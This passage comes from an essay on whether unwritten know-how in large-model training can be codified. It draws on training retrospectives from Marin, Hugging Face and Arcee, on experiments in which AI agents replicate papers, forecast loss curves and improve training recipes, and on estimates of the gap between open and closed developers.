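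Then they looked for a warning sign. The gradient norm measures the strength of the correction that each batch calls for. It was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came before a spike. Training programs commonly scale down any gradient *g* whose norm is above a limit *c*:

g → g × c/‖g‖.

Marin had clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1.0, so a gradient with a norm of 0.8 would pass through unchanged. At about 56,400 steps the team lowered the maximum to 0.2, which would cut that gradient to a quarter of its size, but the spikes continued.

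The engineers noticed that unusually large changes to the weights came even earlier than the large gradients. At about 72,200 steps they began limiting changes that were more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Following a tip from Luca Soldaini, they also added a rule, modelled on one in the OLMo code, that skipped abnormal steps. They then accidentally turned off the limit on weight changes for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

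At about 80,000 steps, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the loss jumped again. The jump was small, but this time the loss settled at a higher level than before, and the team decided the run was in real trouble. The engineers tried several repairs, none of which lasted. They skipped the bad step, rebuilt the record of recent changes kept by the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and tried another optimizer, Muon, which looked promising for a while before the loss began to climb.

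The Marin team finally changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm to the existing model. A language model scores the relevance of earlier tokens by comparing a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys. The score is the product q · k, so if the numbers in both lists grow tenfold, the score grows a hundredfold. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling both lists first. The team kept the trained weights and gradually raised the learning rate again. The spikes disappeared, and although the loss rose at first, it recovered within 6.5 billion tokens, according to the earlier report, or about 10 billion, according to the retrospective. Even the higher figure is less than 0.4% of the training up to that point.

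The effect of QK-Norm is easier to judge in Marin's run than in some other models. *QK-Norm*, an explanation of the technique, notes that the developers of OLMo 2 also moved another normalization step, so it is hard to tell which change made training smoother. Marin's run with QK-Norm started from the same checkpoint as its failed repairs and trained for another 80,000 steps. Raising the learning rate again could also have helped, but the failed repairs make it unlikely that restarting alone was enough.

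A paper on the finished model could have reduced all this to an entry for QK-Norm in a table of settings. A reader who copied the table would probably have avoided the spikes. But someone whose model had already started to spike would also want to know that limiting gradients and weight changes had not stopped the spikes, and that Marin had rescued the model without retraining it from scratch.

Marin's engineers already knew about QK-Norm from other developers' reports, but thought they could do without it because their 8-billion-weight model had been stable and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion weights had gone smoothly. They had the explicit knowledge but misjudged whether it applied, much like Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but not when to use them. They can now advise others to include QK-Norm, but they can't say that every large model needs it, because, according to the retrospective,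 Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without it.

### Shuffling mistakes at three developers

Marin finished the run with a cooldown, in which developers lower the learning rate and use better data. It discarded its first cooldown, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens, because of two further mistakes.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison because test questions had leaked into its training data. The team had changed its processing code to remove them, but the cluster still held an old copy. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these used a different format from the test and made the model worse at handling the standard format.

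The other clue came near step 190,000, when the training loss moved to a new level while the error on held-out text stayed the same. The engineers reasoned that a fault in the model would have affected both, so the training data must have changed. They had been choosing the order of the data with the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N,

where *x* is the position in the training order, *N* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, the formula picks every example exactly once. It can still mix them badly. Suppose that there are 1,000,000 examples, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0. The first 1,000 choices all come from the first 3,000 examples, which might all be from the same website.

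The Marin team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a better shuffling method. The average score on 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. The team had also replaced the mathematics data and added more code, so the gains can't be attributed to the shuffling alone.

A third developer, Arcee AI, had a related problem with its Trinity Large model. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the engineers worried that long documents would span too many consecutive batches. They wrote a program that kept many documents open and read pieces from them at random. Adding it before the last phase of training reduced the variation in loss between steps by a factor of 2.4, although the data mixture changed at the same time.

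Hugging Face, Marin and Arcee all had problems with badly mixed data, although other developers had already stressed the importance of shuffling, as Marin acknowledges. The engineers could not learn from general advice which part of their own software would shuffle badly. The cause was the order of text within documents at Hugging Face, a formula at Marin, and how long documents stayed in use at Arcee. Once the engineers had found each cause, they could describe it easily.

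### Six changes at once

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the model wastes much of its capacity. The report measures the imbalance with

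MaxVio = (largest load − average load)/average load.

Trinity Large has 256 experts in each such layer, plus one that every token uses, and the router chooses four of the 256 for each token. Each of the 256 therefore receives about 1.6% of the tokens on average. If the busiest one receives three times that share, MaxVio is 2.

In the first few runs, the loads looked balanced early on but gradually became uneven. MaxVio then rose suddenly, and the loss stopped improving. The engineers tried a lower learning rate and two changes to the model's normalization. Each helped for a while, but the experts collapsed again. Short of time, the team then made six changes at once, including a new method of balancing the loads, higher numerical precision, and three more ordinary layers without experts at the start of the model.

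The next run stayed stable, but Arcee doesn't know which changes were necessary. Even removing them one at a time would have taken six more runs. A rival couldn't find out by hiring the whole team, because the engineers don't know. This is ignorance rather than tacit knowledge, as it was for the laser builder who could not explain why his second laser failed.

The report's discussion describes all of this, but its table of settings lists six initial ordinary layers without indicating that this wasn't the original plan. The advance description of a talk about the model, AI Council's *Model Systems*, advertises training with "zero loss spikes" and also mentions the six emergency changes. Both can be true, because collapsed experts are a different problem from a loss spike and the team had restarted training before the successful run. But anyone who remembered only the "zero loss spikes" claim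 would think the training went more easily than it did.

### A fix that spread in writing

One of Arcee's repairs began with an earlier problem at Marin. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* records that the loss of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model started rising when the learning rate became very low. The engineers tracked the weights in the output layer and found them growing out of control.

The output layer gives every possible next token a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

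pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σ e^(zⱼ).

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective does not stop all the scores from drifting upwards together. A technique called z-loss discourages this by adding a penalty, usually

λ (log Σ e^(zⱼ))²,

to the quantity that training tries to reduce. Marin set λ to 10⁻⁴, checked that it worked in a short test and used it to finish the run. It kept the penalty for the 32-billion-weight model.

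Arcee had planned to use the same value, but a bug in its code set the penalty to zero. When the scores kept growing, the team followed Marin's published example and added the penalty partway through training. Larger values destabilized the model, so the team settled on 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the planned value. Arcee learned from Marin's records that the penalty could help and could be added during a run, but it had to find a suitable value by experiment.

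### The incidents by kind

The teams don't use Collins's categories, so the placements in the table are inferences from their accounts.

| Incident | What was missing | Closest of Collins's kinds | How others can learn it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3's repeated seed | Nobody on the team knew that two processors were drawing the same random numbers | Unrecognised | From one line of code |
| SmolLM3's noisy loss | A newcomer might not know that the order of text within a batch matters | Mismatched salience | From a paragraph, or an automatic test |
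| SmolLM3's restart | Readers of the July post didn't know that it had happened | Concealed, in Collins's broad sense | From the playbook |
| Marin's early spikes | Experts could not agree whether the curve was dangerous | Ostensive or uncognised, if any of them really had the skill | Partly, from labelled examples |
| Marin's delay in using QK-Norm | The team knew the technique but thought it unnecessary | None; this was explicit knowledge that the team misapplied | From a rule of thumb with exceptions |
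| Marin's leaked test questions | The team overlooked an old copy of the data | None; this was a slip | From an automatic check |
| Trinity Large's collapsed experts | Nobody knew which of six changes had worked | None; nobody has discovered the answer | Only through more experiments |

Most of these lessons can be written as a paragraph or a piece of code once somebody has found them. That counts against the strong claim that much of the essential know-how is hard to write down. But logs are a biased sample, because they contain only what people managed to write down. An engineer who avoids a bad setting by instinct has no incident to report, and may not notice doing so.

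Several of the incidents don't involve tacit knowledge. An experienced team might avoid them because it has more automatic checks or has run more experiments, and an outsider could easily mistake these advantages for tacit knowledge.

Retrospectives also contain errors. Marin warns that its account of the 8-billion-weight model was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies. The SmolLM3 playbook swaps the two labels in an excerpt comparing settings for short and long runs. A knowledgeable reader can spot the mistake from the numbers beneath the labels, but a newcomer trying to copy the test might not. The playbook also gives the time spent on pretraining experiments as 15 days in a table and 20 in the text.

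### What a log leaves to the reader

Even a complete and accurate log might not help a newcomer much, because it doesn't show which signals deserve attention. A large run produces far more measurements than anyone can watch. SmolLM3's loss curve looked healthy despite the seed bug, which showed up in the benchmark scores. At Marin, engineers found the poor shuffle by comparing training loss with held-out loss. Arcee saw a clear sign of collapse in MaxVio, but only after the loads had started to drift. A retrospective makes the important signal easy to see because its author already knows how the run turned out.

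*Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding* describes a training problem that the researcher had not yet solved. The researcher trained a model with 1 billion weights without the usual information about each token's position. The loss jumped and never recovered, and the same thing happened at about the same point with a different seed. Runs that kept even a small amount of position information were much more stable. The original paper on the technique had shown no such spikes, perhaps because its models were very small, and the researcher asked whether the problem was well known. SmolLM3 leaves out position information in only every fourth layer, and Hugging Face's tests found no harm. Someone who read both accounts would still have to guess how much position information a different model could do without.

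Many fixes depend on a particular cluster or software version. Arcee trained on new B300 processors, which early test versions of the PyTorch 2.10 software library did not fully support. Later versions ran more slowly, so the engineers searched through them until they found one that worked well. Exact instructions for this would have helped another team that month but might be useless a year later. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in their AuroraGPT project in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*. They treat failure as normal at scale and list maintaining their own copy of fast-changing software among their main difficulties.

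Low-budget recipes have the same limitation. Luo and colleagues stress that the parts of their Puro-2B recipe depend on one another. For example, the low-precision arithmetic relies on features of the RTX 5090 processor, and the optimizer needs a carefully designed learning-rate schedule. Their $6,900 figure covers 22,514 GPU-hours in the two training phases and excludes the smaller experiments that helped them choose the data. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the recipe, but it understates the cost of adapting it.

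### Turning judgement into routine

Engineers have started writing down some of the judgement that newcomers lack. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains which measurements to compare when training a mixture-of-experts model. If the router sends 300 tokens to an expert with room for 100 and the system drops the rest, a count of processed tokens alone will look normal. The paper therefore recommends recording both the number of tokens routed and the number accepted. It also warns that training speed figures can mislead if engineers deliberately spread the tokens evenly, or measure speed early on, while the router is still changing.

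Other advice, which an experienced engineer might once have passed on in person, is spreading through teaching. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of course slides, ranks ways of dividing a model's training among processors by how much trouble they cause. Students learn to first give each processor a full copy of the model, then split individual blocks of weights, and only then divide the model into successive stages.

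Marin's later runs suggest that a team can turn much of its hard-won experience into routine. Its largest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. In September, Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching predictions. It finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. An earlier model with 129 billion weights had finished within 1% of the loss the team had publicly predicted.

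Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes the reasoning behind the design. The model includes QK-Norm and z-loss from the start. It also uses a version of Muon, the optimizer that had failed to rescue the 32-billion-weight model. The team set the learning rates with a formula fitted to earlier experiments. For the part of the model that uses an optimizer called Adam, it is

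learning rate = 0.087571 × T^(−0.3461) × h^(−0.3448) × √B,

where *T* is the number of training tokens, *h* is the width of the model and *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. Doubling the training tokens lowers the rate by about 21%, while making the batch four times as large doubles it. An engineer who relied on experience might have known only the direction of these changes. The formula comes from Marin's own architecture and optimizer, however, so another team would need to check it before relying on it.

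Even this run did not follow its original plan exactly. Dial's loss curve marks a change in how the processors exchanged data and an update to the data mixture. Marin's practical skill improved along with its documentation, so writing alone does not explain its success. Hall says that Marin's full-time staff had grown from one to ten in about a year, and they had trained many smaller models in that time.

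Outsiders succeeding from published documents would be better evidence that written recipes are enough. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher used an open recipe, based mainly on SmolLM3, to reproduce the main later stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on a single machine within weeks. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a group who took turns training a small model on rented processors and published their code, checkpoints and mistakes. Both accounts come from the people who did the work, and neither project was close to frontier scale, but they show that a small group can get quite far with public instructions and tools.

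### What practitioners say about craft

People who train large models often say it is learned by doing, though most of them have an interest in how others see their work. Hugging Face, whose business benefits when more people build open models, argues that teams improve faster the more often they train, citing Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. It also says that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3. Both claims can be true if practice matters more than team size and those two or three people already have that practice.

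The Google Open Source Blog post *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes one researcher who kept the run going over a summer while mostly working on other projects. It credits the stability of Google's processors and the maturity of the software. Google has an obvious reason to advertise both, but if one person could supervise the run part-time, the software must already have automated much of the routine work.

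Staff at closed companies rarely discuss particular training runs in public. One exception is a conversation about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI released in April 2025. Alex Paino, who worked on the model, estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain a model at the level of GPT-4, although GPT-4.5 had taken a far larger effort. The staff also described a bug that they eventually traced to a basic summing function in PyTorch. In an informal vote on the most likely cause, the correct answer had received the fewest votes. OpenAI chose what to publish, and Paino's five to ten people would have had its code, data and experience, so his estimate is weak evidence of how an outside team would fare. But it does suggest that work which once needed a large group of specialists becomes routine inside the company, and the vote shows that even experienced engineers can have poor instincts about a new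 problem.

The public records cover reinforcement learning least, though small mistakes there may matter a great deal. On the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *notes on pretraining parallelisms* reports a practitioner's view that this stage of training can be biased by slight numerical differences between the program that generates the model's attempts and the program that learns from them. Ordinary users would never notice these differences, but the practitioner thinks they matter greatly for the best results. This is second-hand testimony, although other developers could test it by measuring and correcting the differences.

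*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026), written from the Marin project, says that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what frontier laboratories use, and that very little good training data for it is public. Feuer says other new companies buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams to build their own software. Feuer works for an organisation that promotes open development, so this account also comes from an interested party. If it is right, much of what open developers lack for post-training already exists as code and data that its owners could share. The skill needed to use this code and data well is harder to assess, because the most detailed public retrospectives, including those on SmolLM3's restart and Marin's spikes, cover pretraining.

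## Experiments on recovering unwritten know-how with AI systems

When engineers fail to copy a training run, it is hard to tell what knowledge they lacked, because they bring years of experience that nobody can list or remove. An AI system is easier to experiment on. A researcher can give it only a paper, see how close it gets to the published result, then add the code of related projects or let it run its own program, and measure how much each addition helps. The researcher can also repeat the test with a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the last attempt, which is impossible with people such as the Glasgow physicists who spent a week in Moscow.

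The control is imperfect because a language model has already been trained on much of the technical literature, including many of the field's conventions. These experiments therefore show what a well-read newcomer lacks. That comparison is useful here because engineers at a company trying to catch up with a frontier laboratory have also read the literature.

PaperBench, an early benchmark of this kind that Giulio Starace and colleagues introduced in 2025, grades AI agents on how well their replications of research papers match the originals. An agent may get a low grade either because the paper left out a setting or because the agent could not write the program.

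### Adding resources one level at a time

*What Papers Don't Tell You*, the 2026 paper that borrowed Collins's three terms, approaches this problem by varying the agent's resources across four levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | What the agent gains | Decisions it can now settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The paper | Explicit |
| 1 | The papers it cites and their code | Relational |
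| 2 | The results of running its own attempt, such as error messages, logs and scores | Somatic |
| 3 | Many similar programs from the same research community, and the results of running them | Collective |

Let Rᵢ be the set of decisions that a given agent gets right at level *i*. The definition is then

tacit knowledge = R₃ − R₀,

which means everything in R₃ that is not in R₀. Suppose that a paper depends on 20 decisions. The agent gets 12 right from the paper alone, 15 once it has the cited code, 18 after running its program and 19 after studying many similar programs. Seven decisions count as tacit: three relational, three somatic and one collective.

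The twentieth decision does not count because the agent never recovers it, so the definition excludes any knowledge that cannot be recovered. The definition also depends on the agent. A better agent might get 17 decisions right from the paper alone, which would reduce the paper's tacit knowledge from seven decisions to two even though the paper had not changed.

A system called PaperRepro uses all four levels. It begins with the code of cited papers and marks what it can reuse or adapt. For papers on recommendation systems and time series, more than 70% of its first draft of the program came from this code. It then runs the program, compares the scores with those in the paper and revises the code until they are close or the budget runs out. Separately, it practises on 191 other papers and records habits that recur and improve results.

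The test covered 40 papers from 2025 and early 2026 on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. The researchers measured the gap between the copy's score and the official program's, as a percentage of the larger score. If the official program scores 0.80 and the copy scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A copy that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system and about 80% for a simple general-purpose agent. All of them used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences came from the material and the procedure. However, that model came out in 2025, so its training data may include some of the earlier test papers.

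The researchers then removed one component at a time. On the time-series papers, the gap rose from 9.94% for the complete system to 25.44% without the step that analyses cited code, 38.66% without the recorded habits, and 52.33% when the system could not revise its program after running it. Trying things out therefore mattered most, as it did for the Glasgow group with their 20 suspensions. But these figures don't measure how much tacit knowledge of each kind a paper leaves out. Running a program also exposes the agent's own bugs, and because a crash counts as a 100% gap, ordinary debugging could account for much of the improvement.

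The first recorded habits were simple engineering rules, and later ones concerned training tricks and the design of methods. When the researchers gave these notes to other language models, the models' results improved by about 9% to 13% on average. The paper calls this knowledge collective, but other models could evidently use it once it was written down. In Collins's terms it was probably relational knowledge, which people in the field had but nobody had collected.

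These experiments all used tasks far smaller than frontier training, where an agent could retry after failing and had a target score. A company copying a rival's model can also aim for the rival's published benchmark scores, but each full attempt might cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Predicting how a run will end

Because attempts at that scale are so expensive, engineers need to judge partway through a run how it is likely to end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tests whether language models have learned to do this. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs from public logs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individual developers posted on Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts eight later points.

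Losses and rewards have different units, and some curves are much easier to predict than others. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared every forecast with the crudest one possible, which assumes that the curve will stay at its last observed value. They defined the skill score as

S = 1 − R,

where R is the average ratio of the forecaster's error to the crude forecast's error. Suppose that the crude forecast is off by 0.40 on one run and 0.20 on another, while a language model is off by 0.10 and 0.20. The ratios are 0.25 and 1. Zhao and colleagues use the geometric mean, which here is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, so the model's skill is 0.5. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one that did no better than repeating the last value would score 0.

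Of the 11 language models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, with a skill of 0.66. The best curve-fitting program, LC-PFN, scored 0.62 using only the numbers, with no information about the experiment. The two tied on pretraining, so the language model's small lead came from fine-tuning. Because LC-PFN did almost as well without information about the settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score is weak evidence that it understands training.

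Reward curves from reinforcement learning are noisier, and knowledge of the experiment helped more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, against 0.13 for the best curve fitter. It scored 0.33 with the curve alone, so about a third of its lead came from reading the settings, description and code. On fine-tuning, however, the same information lowered its score by 0.19. The definition in *What Papers Don't Tell You* assumes that more resources never make an agent worse, which seems wrong for at least some models.

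Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models. In half of these runs, a change to the code froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150. The forecasters saw only the curve before that point and a description of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead would have been right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But all 36 pairs involved the same change, so one correct judgement was enough to get every pair right. When the runs differed in the length of their final cooldown, a subtler change, Claude Opus 5 was right in 73% of pairs.

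Zhao and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowing a technique: describing it, implementing it and anticipating its effect on a run. One of their tests suggests that the third level can itself be divided, because models can recognise a setting's effect in a finished curve and still fail to account for it in a forecast. They showed the models two complete curves and two sets of settings and asked which settings had produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time. But when Zhao and colleagues matched settings to curves using the models' own forecasts, the accuracy was close to chance.

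No forecaster reliably identified runs that were going to fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned run length away, the best language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. They did worse when the failure was further away. If engineers accepted false alarms on one in five healthy runs, only one monitor would have caught at least half of the failures, and it tracked the quantity used to classify 38 of the runs as failures.

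The loss curve may give too little warning of problems. Marin's engineers found that large changes to the weights came before their loss spikes, and a forecaster who sees only the loss can't see those changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving models the gradients, outputs and checkpoints that a human engineer would inspect. They did not include human engineers among the forecasters, so their results don't show how much of engineers' judgement the models have acquired. The logs also leave out why someone chose to do a run, and that choice may need the most judgement.

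### The value of earlier runs

An experienced engineer remembers how similar runs went. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by searching a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings and adding their complete curves to GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions, which reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%, which could have been chance. Adding three runs picked at random made almost no difference. A larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a close match.

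Tools and extra turns did not make up for missing information. Zhao and colleagues ran the two best models as agents, with the files, a programming environment and up to twenty turns for each question. The agents fitted curves and read code, and some could also search the literature. They cost between 2 and 18 times as much as a single answer, and their skill changed by at most 0.11 in either direction.

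A small model can also learn from past runs through training. Zhao and colleagues trained an open model with 2 billion weights on 918 logged runs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It then predicted loss curves about as well as Claude Opus 5. On 129 later runs started by other people, it scored 0.72, close to the 0.74 of the two large language models. An ordinary statistical method, trained on past runs without any language model, scored 0.76. Anyone with enough good logs therefore seems able to recover much of what an engineer learns from watching loss curves, without needing a sophisticated model.

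A larger, 9-billion-weight version of the small model, however, predicted reinforcement learning rewards slightly less accurately than the crude forecast, and training it on thousands more public runs made its predictions much worse. Most of the added runs came from pretraining, so the model may have learned patterns that don't apply to rewards. A later version reached a skill of 0.22 on a separate set of reward curves. The poor early results fit Feuer's complaint that little good material on reinforcement learning is public, though reward curves may also be harder to predict even with plenty of data.

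The quality of the logs mattered too. On runs posted by individual developers, who recorded far fewer measurements, Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better logs to the same density and added similar noise, they could account for nearly all of the drop. A laboratory that wants AI systems to learn from its experience has to record it in detail, including the settings and code of runs that nobody expects to look at again.

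### Describing what experts do

Being able to predict a curve isn't enough to show people how to train a better model. Passing an expert's skill on to another person requires putting it into words, and experts are often bad at this. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could describe experts' skill by studying their decisions. They chose mathematics tutoring, where the decisions are easy to collect.

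Cho and colleagues used 700 short conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. For every mistake, they had a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, examples of both and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, they also used a three-step procedure that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors.

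They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, divided them into groups of 85 to 99, and gave each group different advice for replying to new mistakes. Those given the steps that GPT-4o had derived from the conversations scored closer to the experts than those given the steps from the interviews. GPT-4o's own replies also improved when it followed the steps it had derived. The steps it wrote without seeing any conversations were less useful, so it had learned something from the examples.

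Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell and that a language model can be used to put some of that knowledge into words. This suggests that a skill can sometimes be written down even when an expert can't explain it. Working from what experts do also avoids the mistake Xerox made.

GPT-4o both wrote the advice and scored the replies, so the scores may reflect its own biases. Cho and colleagues checked its scoring against experienced tutors, but on only 40 conversations. The advice mostly captured how experts communicate, such as by correcting a child gently, which may be easier to describe than how they work out what the child has misunderstood.

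Repeating the experiment in an AI laboratory would require a record of many situations and what an expert did in each. Training logs contain the situations and some of the decisions. Engineers' debates over whether to stop a run would be even more useful, but closed companies have little reason to share them.

### Agents that write their own recipes

Agents can also gain experience by running experiments themselves. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents three published recipes to improve. An agent proposed a change, edited the code and submitted it. A separate program that the agent could not alter then measured the result. Once the work began, people did not choose experiments or repair failed ones.

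| Task | Starting score | Best score | Change | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text with a model of at most 16 megabytes, trained in 10 minutes on eight processors (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 |
| Get the best benchmark score from a small language model within a fixed training time (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible (lower is better) | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | −4.59% | 97 |

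The starting recipe in the first task was already the best public entry in a competition, which helps explain the small gain. In the second task, one agent noticed that part of the model used a slow method of calculation and replaced that method. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data. An engineer might have reasoned the same way, though Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined known techniques and invented nothing comparable to the Transformer.

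Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the system kept. Another 592 ran properly but didn't help, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a rule. The agents compensated for poor judgement by making many attempts that each used little compute. In the first task, 900 trials used at most about 1,200 GPU-hours of training, but nobody could make that many attempts at a frontier run.

Ning and colleagues also tested the value of keeping a record. Each agent started with no memory of earlier sessions but could read a shared log of what others had tried, why, and what had happened, including crashes. In the first 200 trials of the competition task, agents with this log improved the score by 0.73% and found 16 improvements, compared with 0.33% and three improvements for agents without it. Dividing the work among specialists mattered less, since ten general agents that shared the log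 reached 0.60%.

These agents resemble laboratory staff who never meet and can share what they learn only in writing. They still made progress, and more than half of it appears to have come from the log. Each condition was tested with only one sequence of trials, so luck may have affected the comparison. The agents also began with a great deal of shared knowledge, because people had written their instructions and reference notes, and their language model had been trained on other people's code. Within those limits, a written record of failures conveyed much of the know-how that Collins thought passed through personal contact.

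### Agents inside OpenAI

Closed companies now use agents for their own research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some figures from November on which parts of the work the agents can already do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

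The order is surprising if one expects machines to struggle most with tacit skills. Watching a training run seems to depend on experience, while code for serving models is text that programmers can usually test. The results suggest that a task can be very hard for a machine even if all the relevant knowledge is explicit, perhaps because it has many parts that must fit together. An agent's failure is therefore poor evidence that a task depends on unwritten knowledge.

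The 79% figure is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models could not reliably predict failures. Noticing that a run has gone wrong is easier than predicting that it will, and OpenAI's agents may have had access to much more than a single curve. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to hand over and could explain what to look for, so the researchers may have supplied some of the necessary judgement.

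OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. Knowing which tasks an agent does well is itself a new piece of know-how, and people who learn it will get better results from the same agent.

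OpenAI's researchers still complain about AI agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The company published these staff interviews itself, though the complaints about "AI slop" suggest that they were not purely promotional.

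Delegating work to agents may also lead researchers to write down more of what they know, because they have to describe each task and correct the agent in words when it goes wrong. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If the company keeps the transcripts, it is accumulating a large written record of how its researchers work without asking anyone to write a manual.

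### Who has the logs

A model trained on logs can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. People cannot read this knowledge from the model's weights or from an engineer's brain, but they can copy the weights in minutes, so for a laboratory's practical purposes the knowledge is codified. Zhao and colleagues have released their small trained forecasters, so anyone can use what those models learned from other people's runs.

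Unwritten know-how may soon stop protecting the leading companies. Open projects such as Marin publish detailed logs, and the best forecasters in TEA LEAVES were commercial models that anyone can pay to use. A university group that can't afford an experienced engineer can show its loss curve to one of these models and get a useful prediction, at least for ordinary pretraining. The agents that Ning and colleagues used can search for improvements to any public recipe that is cheap enough to run.

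The same experiments also give a reason to expect the opposite. Past runs helped GPT-5.6 Sol most when they were very similar to the one it had to predict. In one version of the test, Zhao and colleagues gave the model related runs found by searching for matching words. These runs reduced its error by 42% when none came from the same sweep, a group of runs that differ only in the settings under test. When runs from the same sweep were allowed, the reduction was 81%, on a somewhat smaller set of questions. A company planning its next frontier model can search its own earlier models and experiments, while its rivals have only the closest public runs. The public logs also help least with reinforcement learning, where the best closed companies have probably done the most work.

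Inside a closed company, codification could turn tacit knowledge into concealed knowledge. Know-how that used to depend on a few people's memories would be stored in a database and private model weights, which the company could use on every new project and keep from everyone else. Kimble's warning that codified knowledge is easier to imitate would still apply if any of it leaked.

The effect on the gap depends on who speeds up more. In the earlier example of a leader that made 10 unwritten discoveries a year, while its rivals learned a twentieth of the outstanding ones, the lead settled at 200 discoveries. Suppose that public logs and better agents let the rivals learn twice as fast, which on its own would halve the lead to 100. If private logs meanwhile let the leader make discoveries three times as fast, the lead becomes

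30/(1/10) = 300.

The rivals would be learning faster than ever and falling further behind.

Nobody has measured either rate directly. The Rundown AI reports a related estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. If unwritten discoveries at closed companies have sped up by a similar factor, open developers would have to learn nearly twice as fast as before to keep the gap from widening. That seems possible for pretraining, where good logs are public and small models can learn from them, but much less likely for reinforcement learning unless someone publishes good logs.

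## What estimates of the open-closed gap can say about tacit knowledge

Nobody has measured how quickly the leading companies make unwritten discoveries, but several groups have tried to measure how far ahead those companies' models are. If an analyst could subtract the part of the lead that comes from chips, data and known secrets, the rest might come from tacit knowledge. The analyst would first have to express chips, data and methods in the same unit.

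### Effective compute

The usual unit is effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

The efficiency gain is how many times as much computing an older method would need to reach the same capability. If a standard recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach some score and a team reaches it with 10²⁴, the team's gain is 3. A company with four times a rival's computing and three times its efficiency has 12 times the rival's effective compute.

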